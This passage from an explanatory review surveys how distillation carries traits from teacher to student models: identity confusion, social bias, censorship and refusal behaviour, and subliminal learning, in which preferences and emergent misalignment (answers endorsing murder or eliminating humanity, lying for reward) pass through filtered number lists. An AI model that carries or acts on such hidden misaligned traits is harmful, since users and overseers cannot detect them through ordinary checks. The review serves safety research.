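When told that it was Claude, GLM changed its answers a great deal, partly toward a caricature. It wrote "I appreciate" in 61 per cent of responses, which the real Claude hardly ever did in this comparison. Kimi, which had called itself Claude unprompted, barely changed and used Claude's characteristic opening about an eighth as often as Claude did. The researchers picked these habits by hand, so the comparison is exploratory.

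The safety results were not specific to Claude either. In scenarios that promised a reward for a false statement, GLM made the statement 63 to 69 per cent of the time without instructions and 22 per cent of the time when given Claude's identity. Any other assistant identity had about the same effect, with rates between 20 and 40 per cent. Kimi made false statements in about 1 per cent of trials under every identity. Claude and GPT-5.2 also had rates near zero, so Kimi's low rate doesn't indicate which of them, if either, it learned from.

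This experiment changed only the instructions, not the weights, so it can't show how Claude's name got into Kimi. The post also cites probes by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which Kimi K3 produced dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models don't use these names for themselves, so Kimi probably didn't learn them from ordinary Claude answers. The names appear in public programming documentation and could also have been in the records of a distillation project. A controlled test would train one copy of a base model on Claude's answers with the name removed and another on web pages that mention Claude, then ask both who they are.

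### Social and political bias

Training data written by a model can also contain that model's assumptions about people. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies of people in six professions, including nurse, professor and software engineer. They fine-tuned the same model on sets of 3,600 biographies, of which 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent were synthetic and the rest real. They then tested how well each fine-tuned model could identify a person's profession from a real biography.

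At every share of synthetic text, accuracy improved on men's biographies and fell on women's. The model's salary recommendations generally rose for both sexes, but more for men. Most of the synthetic biographies came from prompts designed to bring out a bias, but the set that produced the widest disparities in hiring recommendations came from neutral prompts that did not mention gender.

That result is surprising because the neutral set contained more women than men in every profession except architecture. A developer who counted the women in it would have found no shortage. Li and colleagues tried putting a warning label on the synthetic text, masking words that identified a group, and adding an extra term to the loss. Each remedy helped with only some tasks.

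The direction of the bias also depends on the model. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with synthetic ones, and the recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. They suggest that OpenAI's earlier training for fairness explains the reversal, but they did not test this. Their main experiments trained each model on its own output, so the results show how a bias can grow within one model but don't establish that it would pass to another.

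A teacher's fairness may not pass on either. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) applied eight methods of reducing bias to teachers and then distilled them into students. In many cases the students relied more than their teachers on misleading features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. Transfer worked best when teacher and student were similar in size.

When two deployed models share a political lean, the cause may again be common web sources rather than distillation. A study in *Nature*, described in Fortune by Osmonbekov (2026), found that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, which can be explained without distillation from a Chinese model. A lean from web pages should be strongest in the languages of those pages and already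 exist in the base model. If the lean appears only after fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, distillation is the better explanation.

The developer's prompts can also give the teacher's answers a slant they wouldn't normally have. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to create "censorship-safe alternatives" to policy-sensitive queries. A student trained on those answers would learn a political caution that came from DeepSeek's prompts rather than Claude's usual behaviour.

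### Refusals and safety behaviour

A conspicuous trait can disappear almost entirely in distillation, as it did with censorship in DeepSeek's R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China that R1 censored but three models from OpenAI and Meta did not treat as harmful. In 97.3 per cent of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. In the rest, it refused outright. The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the same prompts.

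The likely reason is that DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples, mostly about reasoning, included very few on these subjects. To test how many would be enough, Naseh and colleagues added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the result, and asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. The student model censored 82 per cent of its answers when ten examples were added and 95.5 per cent when 30 were added. When ten added examples all used the same refusal sentence, it censored 98.5 per cent.

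Thirty examples are under 3 per cent of that training set, and a developer who tested only the student's abilities could easily miss their effect. The student scored 81.2 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 84.6 per cent for a student trained without those examples, and it scored slightly higher on two other reasoning tests. Censorship also spread to other Chinese subjects, and the student more often left out its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

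Refusals of dangerous requests are harder to trace to a teacher, because fine-tuning can weaken them whether a person or a model wrote the training text. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on either human or synthetic data can remove a model's safeguards. To attribute the loss to the teacher, a researcher would have to fine-tune a second copy of the student on human-written solutions to the problems the teacher solved, and show that this copy stayed safer.

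The evidence on R1's students is mixed even without that control. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared the six students with the models they started from. The students were less accurate at identifying risky content (74.00 per cent, down from 76.17), but they also gave fewer harmful answers (3.13 per cent, down from 5.58). Five of the six started from base models, which had not had an assistant's usual safety training and so may rarely have refused requests in the first place.

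Training a student on a teacher's safe answers does not reliably make it safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes students that still gave harmful answers after training on safe responses from R1. The paper traces the problem to the reasoning before those responses, which often showed no awareness of the danger or wavered about whether to help. Removing every example with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6 per cent of the data. As with the mathematics solutions, checking only the final answer left the rest of the teacher's output unfiltered.

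A student's safety also depends on which refusals it is trained on. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students fine-tuned on a teacher's refusals became easier to trick into giving harmful answers and worse at arithmetic. Leaving out refusals of borderline requests repaired much of the damage to safety but not to arithmetic. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had more success with safety examples that the student generated itself. Training on these examples cut Qwen3 8B's score on a combined safety measure from 19.57 to 4.50 (lower is better), with little loss of reasoning ability.

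Students may also copy the form of a teacher's caution without its substance. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that on some prompts, R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused or complied depending on the first sentence of its reasoning. A Qwen student of R1 showed the same pattern, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that the students had learned to imitate deliberation. This is a guess based on three models that differ in many other ways. A better test would train one copy of a base model by distillation and another by reinforcement learning.

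Whether a student acquires a teacher's refusal habit can depend on how much of the teacher's probabilities it is trained on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with a teacher that had been made to refuse any prompt containing a certain trigger. Students trained on the teacher's text acquired the habit weakly or not at all, because the text seldom showed it, while students trained on the teacher's probabilities could acquire much more of it. But text can sometimes pass on a trait it never shows. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that a teacher's readiness to accept harm passed to students through its answers to ordinary reasoning questions.

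## How a trait can pass through data that has nothing to do with it

A developer can delete a word like "goblin" from the training text, but searching for words can't find a trait that the text never shows. Cloud, Le and colleagues named the transfer of such traits in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) and warned that filtering might not prevent it, even in principle. Their full study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and other groups have since tried to repeat and explain the results.

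### Owls in number sequences

For their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They made one copy the teacher by giving it a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They then had the teacher continue short lists of numbers, a task unrelated to owls.

The teacher produced 30,000 continuations. A program deleted any that were not correctly formatted lists of numbers, between 23 and 38 per cent depending on the teacher, and the team kept a random 10,000 of the rest. The student, a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on these lists for ten passes and never received the owl prompt.

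The team then asked the student 50 versions of the question "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", 200 times each. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Students also moved toward their teachers' favourites in tests with nine other animals and trees.

Two sets of controls help identify the cause. A student trained on number lists from a copy without a system prompt showed no comparable shift, so training on numbers alone was not enough to cause it. Students whose teachers preferred a different animal also did not name the target animal more often, and often named it less. The preference also appeared in stories and multiple-choice questions, though more weakly and with some exceptions.

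The teachers also passed on their preferences through computer code. Cloud and colleagues had them write short Python programs without comments and deleted any program containing the target word. They then used GPT-4.1 to find subtler references, which led them to remove less than 1 per cent more. The students still shifted toward their teachers' favourites.

Even a skill can pass this way, at least if the student already has some of it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher fine-tuned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which it did correctly 95.2 per cent of the time. After a student was trained on that teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, its accuracy at letter counting rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

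### A misaligned teacher

Cloud and colleagues tested a dangerous trait as well as the harmless preference for owls. To do this, they made a misaligned teacher using emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give illegal advice and assert that AI should enslave humans when answering questions unrelated to programming. On a chosen set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

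Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the implied intent matters more than the code. Adding a security hole to a program without telling the user is harmful, and the model may generalise from that. They also found the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

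In emergent misalignment, an expert reading the training data could see what was wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues added a stage in which the data looked harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the resulting model continue lists of numbers. Two control teachers continued lists too, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested.

This time the filter also banned 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, 911 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). This was necessary because when Betley and colleagues had earlier instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", its lists often contained 666 and 911, and models trained on those lists became misaligned.

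The students were fresh copies of GPT-4.1, each trained on 10,000 filtered lists. They answered eight neutral questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and another model judged the answers. The insecure-code teacher's student gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time. The control teachers' students did so less than 1 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4.1 never did.

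A second version used written reasoning about primary-school mathematics, which is closer to what developers train on. The team deleted solutions with wrong answers and any that a judge model scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment. This removed 56 per cent of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12 and 23 per cent of the control teachers'. The student trained on the misaligned teacher's remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for the controls. Some of that student's misaligned answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity.

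These percentages don't measure how often such a student would misbehave in ordinary use, because the test questions ended with instructions that resembled the training task, such as a request for roughly nine more words, one per line. Cloud and colleagues found that these instructions made the effect larger. The comparison with the controls is still fair because they answered the same questions.

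### The search for hidden meaning

The trait may have passed through because the filters missed some clues to it, though Cloud and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this explanation. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) give an example of such a clue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. A model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives.

The number lists could contain only 16 different characters (digits, spaces and punctuation), which makes it hard to express "owl". People inspected the most frequent answers and found no sign of the trait, and a model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. When the team put the training examples in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training it on them, the model did not reliably name the target animal more often, even with the whole dataset in the prompt.

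All of these checks could miss a very faint clue, but two other results are harder to explain by such a clue. Students built on a different base model mostly failed to acquire the preference, even though a clue based on a common saying should work for any model that knows the saying. Shuffling the numbers also greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Since shuffling keeps every nine in the data, a surplus of nines can't account for most of the transfer.

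The evidence from numbers is stronger than the evidence from mathematics. The judge that screened the mathematical solutions could hardly tell the misaligned teacher's work from an aligned teacher's, and at the chosen threshold it rejected 37.3 per cent of the aligned solutions. The misaligned teacher's solutions may have looked normal, or the judge may have been poor at spotting what was wrong with them.

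### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training a student to imitate a teacher moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever data is used. The derivation is short when the student's loss is a squared error.

Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and f(x; θ) the outputs of a model with weights θ on an input x. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change d in its weights. Let J be the Jacobian at θ₀, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

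$$f(x;\theta_0+d)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+Jd$$

The student still has the weights θ₀. It trains to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\lVert f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0+d)\rVert^2$$

At θ₀, the gap between the two sets of outputs is −Jd, so the gradient of the loss is −JᵀJd. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient. With a learning rate α, the student's step s and its inner product with the teacher's change are

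$$s=\alpha J^{\top}Jd,\qquad d\cdot s=\alpha\,d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd=\alpha\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's, whether the input x is a photograph, a list of numbers or random noise. If the teacher's step lowered some loss, such as one that is lower when the model names owls, a small enough step by the student lowers that loss too, unless the inner product is exactly zero. Cloud and colleagues prove the same for the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

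Suppose a model has two weights and one output, and α is 1. The first weight controls the preference for owls, and the teacher changed only that weight, so d = (1, 0). For some list of numbers, let J = (0.6, 0.8). Then Jd = 0.6, so the student's step is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and its inner product with d is 0.36.

The student has gained 0.36 of the teacher's preference for owls from a list of numbers. It has also moved 0.48 along the second weight, which the teacher never changed. More training on the same list would change nothing, because the student's output on it now equals the teacher's: 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.6. A different list can cancel the movement along the second weight. With J = (0.8, −0.6), the step from θ₀ would be (0.64, −0.48), and the two steps add up to (1, 0), exactly the teacher's change. Real networks are never this tidy, but the example shows how varied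 inputs can together reveal what the teacher changed, even though none of them is about owls.

The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, that both take a single small step, and that the student trains on the teacher's full outputs. If they start from different weights, the student's step depends mainly on how the two starting models differ and would be almost the same if the teacher had never acquired the trait. The theorem sets no minimum size for the effect. The inner product can be tiny, and it is zero if the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on the chosen inputs. A small shift in the student's weights may also never change any of its answers.

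The language-model experiments did not meet most of these assumptions, since the students took many steps and trained on sampled, filtered text. The theorem therefore helps explain the effect but does not predict the jump from 12 to 60 per cent.

A small image classifier comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Cloud and colleagues gave a network the usual ten outputs for handwritten digits, plus 50 extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on digits using only the ten ordinary outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the 50 extra outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy, although it had never trained on digits or their labels. It had less to learn from than the student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s, which received the teacher's probability for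 "3".

### What the student learns

The theorem applies to any neural network, so it cannot explain why a particular language model links owls to particular numbers. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) made the earliest specific proposal, token entanglement. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but represents each with only a few thousand values. The representations therefore overlap, and raising the probability of one token can also raise that of an unrelated one.

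In Qwen2.5 7B, the tokens "owl" and "087" overlap in this way. On this account, the owl prompt makes the teacher produce "087" slightly more often, and training on the lists then raises the student's probability of both "087" and "owl". Zur and colleagues also produced the effect without training. When they told the model that it loved the number 23, it named the cat as its favourite animal 90 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

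They also tested whether unlikely tokens carry the signal, by preventing a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from choosing any token with a probability below 5 per cent. The transfer's success rate fell from 60 per cent to about 28, so unlikely tokens can explain only part of the transfer. Another difficulty for the entanglement explanation is that a student that prefers cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Entanglement should make the student more likely to say "cat" in any context.

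Simon Schrodi and collaborators removed the entangled tokens from the data and found that students still acquired the trait. They traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would continue the same list differently. An owl teacher might write 4 where a lion teacher would write 6. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappears when training skips those positions. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not why learning to write 4 should lead a model to prefer owls.

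Entanglement may still contribute. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing the overlap between a target token and its neighbouring number tokens reduced transfer to zero, while removing a random overlap left it intact. The paper nevertheless concludes that entanglement is not the main cause of transfer through number sequences.

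The importance of individual numbers may also vary between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer survived in Pythia, a family of small research models, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in small OLMo models. Entanglement could explain the Pythia result fairly well, but in OLMo, as in GPT-4.1 nano, most of the signal must lie in the order and context of the numbers.

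Blank and colleagues proposed a more complete explanation in June 2026. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift the model's behaviour, for example toward happier or more Shakespearean prose. Blank and colleagues argue that the owl prompt affects the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

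To test this, they measured two average differences in activations over many number prompts x. Write h₀ for the activations of the original model and h<sub>S</sub> for those of the trained student:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_0(\text{owl prompt},x)-h_0(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_S(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h_0(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

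During training, the student's vector became steadily more aligned with the teacher's, while the vector of a student trained on ordinary numbers barely aligned with it. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced much of the preference without any training. Cancelling it in the trained student removed more than half of the preference.

The results on the teacher's side were clearer. When Blank and colleagues kept the system prompt but removed the vector while the teacher wrote the lists, the lists passed on almost none of the preference. The lists did pass it on when the researchers added the vector without the prompt.

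On this account, a steering vector that makes a model write about owls also disturbs its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes any mention of owls but leaves the disturbance. A student model with the same internal layout can reproduce the disturbance by adopting the vector, which makes it favour owls too. A model with a different layout would not represent owls by the same vector.

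The account also predicts which traits won't pass. Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for 16 animals and found that the better a vector worked when added directly to the original model, the more strongly the preference passed through numbers (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model's answers, and the student didn't acquire those preferences.

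In November, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) connected a student trained on numbers to an image generator. The generator drew the student's favourite animal more often than before. Much of the shift in how the system represented images came from a constant component of the student's change. This supports the steering-vector explanation, since a steering vector would produce such a component.

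Hadley and Gultepe dispute that this explanation covers the original experiment. They compared students of teachers given a system prompt with students of teachers given a steering vector. The students of steered teachers reproduced the vector, even at the layer where the researchers had applied it. The students of prompted teachers showed no such match, although their preferences had shifted as much or more. A single steering vector trained directly on a prompted teacher's lists didn't reliably pass on the preference.

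The missing match is weaker evidence than it looks. Hadley and Gultepe derived their comparison vector from the request "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the effect of the system prompt. A prompted student could have learned the second vector without matching the first. Hadley and Gultepe's failed attempt to train a vector is a better objection because it doesn't depend on the choice of comparison vector, but they added the vector at only one layer, and a system prompt alters every layer.

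Hadley and Gultepe attribute the effect to accidental structure in the weights, which a teacher and student share if they are copies of the same model. If that is right, adding random noise to the weights should strengthen the transfer, whereas it should weaken a signal based on meaning. They added such noise to a model and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

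This result is compatible with a steering vector, since Blank and colleagues also hold that the vector's effect on numbers is specific to each model. The disagreement is over whether one vector can fully describe what the student learns. For a prompted teacher, it seems to capture a large part of the change but not all of it, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. They worked mostly with animal preferences from system prompts, so it is still unclear whether the misalignment that Cloud and colleagues transferred works the same way.

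### How the training method changes the effect

Most of these experiments with open models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes each large table of weights W₀ and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here α is a scaling factor, not the learning rate, and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. A 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights has 16 million entries, but a change of rank 1 needs only 8,000 trainable numbers.

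Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected the first finding in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Low ranks need a higher learning rate, and when the researchers tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased.

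After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so 87 per cent is close to a worst case. Penalising large changes to the weights, which developers do to keep fine-tuning from altering a model too much, also made transfer stronger.

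They suggest that such restrictions favour simple solutions. A less restricted student can learn the quirks of the number lists separately, but a more restricted one needs a single small change that fits them all, and adopting the teacher's preference is such a change. This fits well with the steering-vector account and with Nief and colleagues' finding that, below rank 64, the main direction of the learned change was enough to produce most of the effect.

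Transfer can still occur when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports it for teachers with a steering vector. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights took orders of magnitude more lists than training a rank-2 student, and that repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect. The same three works obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues had also concluded that it requires an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

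The wording of the system prompt matters too. Nief and colleagues used different system prompts to train Qwen students on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, then tested each student with every prompt. The table gives the share of answers that named the wolf for students trained at rank 32. Without this training, the share was 8.9 per cent.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
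|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

One student model named the wolf in nearly every answer under one prompt but hardly ever under another. Nief and colleagues could switch most of the effect on or off by applying the learned change only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. A safety test could therefore miss an inherited trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. A test can also miss the trait if it only asks for one-word answers. Feng and colleagues describe students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday replies.

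### The Zurich replication

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 models that Cloud and colleagues used, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiments exactly. In September, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the test of animal preferences at the University of Zurich on three open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Ministral 8B (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

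The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen it varied by animal, and students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than students trained on ordinary numbers did.

Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. It also became less likely to refuse questions about favourite politicians. Preferences still passed, though generally less strongly, when the training data contained chess moves instead of numbers.

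For every animal except the panda, transfer grew as the researchers shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then to one. They had expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect by leaving less room for a hidden signal. They suggest that with fewer possible answers, the teacher's preference repeatedly affects the same few tokens, which concentrates the signal.

They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the panda teacher's about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But a difference too small to identify a single list can still add up over the 10,000 lists a student trains on, so a developer who checks examples one at a time could easily miss it.

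The result for Ministral suggests that some models may be resistant, but researchers would have to repeat the test over a range of learning rates before concluding that Ministral is. Van der Weijden and colleagues used the same rank and learning rate for all three models, and Feng and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on both. Results for Llama 3.1 also vary widely between studies. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe saw students name the teacher's animal almost every time.

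Chance may also partly explain why the results for some animals moved the wrong way. The Zurich team trained five students per animal, all on the same set of lists. Nief and colleagues found that generating a new set of lists changes the result much more than repeating the training does, so the five students may give similar results and still be unrepresentative.

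## What changes with a different model family, mixed data or many generations

In most experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, the student trains only on the teacher's text, and no further model is trained on the student's output. A company that collects answers from Claude or GPT, by contrast, usually trains its own base model on them, mixes them with other text, and may later use the finished model to write data for the next one.

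### Teachers and students from different families

Cloud and colleagues tested four OpenAI models as both teachers and students: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o. They again used number lists, and included only animal preferences that both models in a pair could pass to copies of themselves. Each model passed its preferences to its own copies, but only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reliably passed them to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, those two models share an initialization that mini and nano do not. In a second test, GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B mostly failed to influence each other.

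The experiment in which a small network learned handwritten digits from meaningless extra outputs shows that a shared initialization is not strictly necessary. A student with different initial weights did not learn the digits at first. Cloud and colleagues then trained this student to match the extra outputs the teacher had produced before learning digits. When the student next imitated the trained teacher, it learned to recognise some digits. More of the preliminary training raised its accuracy to as much as about 37 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This test used only three extra outputs instead of 50, which probably lowered the accuracy. Differences in the number or width of layers mattered much less than the preliminary matching.

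The theorem suggests why this works. Once imitation has removed most of the difference between the two starting models, the student mainly copies what the teacher has learned since its own starting point.

Cloud and colleagues point out that developers routinely imitate other models. A company that has trained on one version of a competitor's chatbot might therefore be more likely to pick up hidden traits from the next version. But the digit student could match the teacher's exact outputs, while a competitor usually gets only text. The researchers also did not try the preliminary stage with language models.

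Later experiments have found weak transfer between language models that share no initialization. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same million lists of numbers, written by a copy of Qwen with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few per cent. Before training, Llama never named it in 1,000 answers. A second Llama trained on ordinary Qwen lists would have been a better comparison, since training on any numbers can change a model's answers.

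Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small research models whose training histories are public. For each pairing, they trained many students with different settings and counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among only those students, so the typical gain across all students was smaller.

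| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initialization, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initialization and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initialization and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 points |
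| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than would be expected by chance. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability, which a developer would notice and avoid. OLMo students showed little of this damage.

Tang and colleagues also tested a method like the one Alibaba used for its small Qwen3 models, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even in a text that mentions no animals. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost none of the preference passed from the smallest Pythia model to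 a larger one once the team left animal names out of the loss. Much of the transfer is therefore ordinary distillation of information about bears. This transfer matters mainly for companies that distil their own models or open ones.

A model can also pass on a trait more readily than it acquires one. With this method, the smallest Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. So if a developer tests a teacher on a copy of itself and finds no transfer, other students may still acquire the trait.

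In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note that traits can also pass between different models when the prompts used to generate the training data cover a broad range of subjects.

Strong inheritance of hidden traits is most likely between models from one company or one family of open models. DeepSeek's specialist models, for example, start from the same base model as the general model that trains on their output. A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers has a different base, so it is much more likely to inherit traits that are visible in the text than hidden ones.

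### Diluting the teacher's text

Hu and colleagues tested dilution by replacing part of a 10,000-example training set with number lists that carried no preference, some random and others from an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5 7B. The student's preference for the teacher's animal generally grew with the share of lists from the biased teacher. Eagles were an exception, because students often answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal.

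The squared-error model behind the theorem predicts a simple form of dilution. As before, let d be the teacher's change in weights and J the table of how the outputs respond to each weight. Suppose a share w of the training examples comes from the changed teacher, the rest comes from the unchanged starting model, and both use the same inputs. The student looks for the change δ that minimises

$$w\,\lVert J(\delta-d)\rVert^2+(1-w)\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$$

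The minimum is where Jδ = wJd. If half of the examples are neutral, the student's outputs on the lists move half as far as the teacher's did. The student's answers about animals don't necessarily change half as much as the teacher's, because a small shift in weights can leave a model's favourite animal the same while a slightly larger shift changes it.

Human-written text may dilute a trait less than the neutral lists in the formula do. Those lists pull the student back toward its old behaviour on the same inputs that carry the trait. A page of history involves different outputs, so a student may be able to fit both the page and the teacher's lists.

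Hu and colleagues also kept the total number of examples fixed, so a smaller share of biased lists always meant fewer of them. But a small share of a large training set can still be many lists. For example, 10,000 lists would be under 1 per cent of the 1.4 million examples Microsoft used for Phi-4-reasoning. Feng and colleagues got strong transfer from 500,000 distinct lists even when they trained all the student's weights, but they didn't mix in other text, so it is still unclear whether the share or the number of biased examples matters more. An experiment that varied one and held the other constant, with human prose making up the rest of the data, would be much closer to a developer's situation.

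### A training method that reduces the transfer

A developer can also change how the student trains. In September 2026, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, proposed "liminal training", which penalises the student for moving away from the starting model's predictions. If p₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities and p<sub>S</sub> for the student's, the loss at time t is

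$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_S)$$

The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero. This is meant to hold the student in place early, when it might pick up the trait, and let it learn the task later.

Yanagisawa and colleagues tested liminal training on five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Ordinary training on a biased teacher's number lists raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for liminal training. When the training data was reasoning about mathematics problems, liminal training reduced the average rise from 3.32 points to 0.85, though Gemma's rise was still 4.14 points, down from 13.32.

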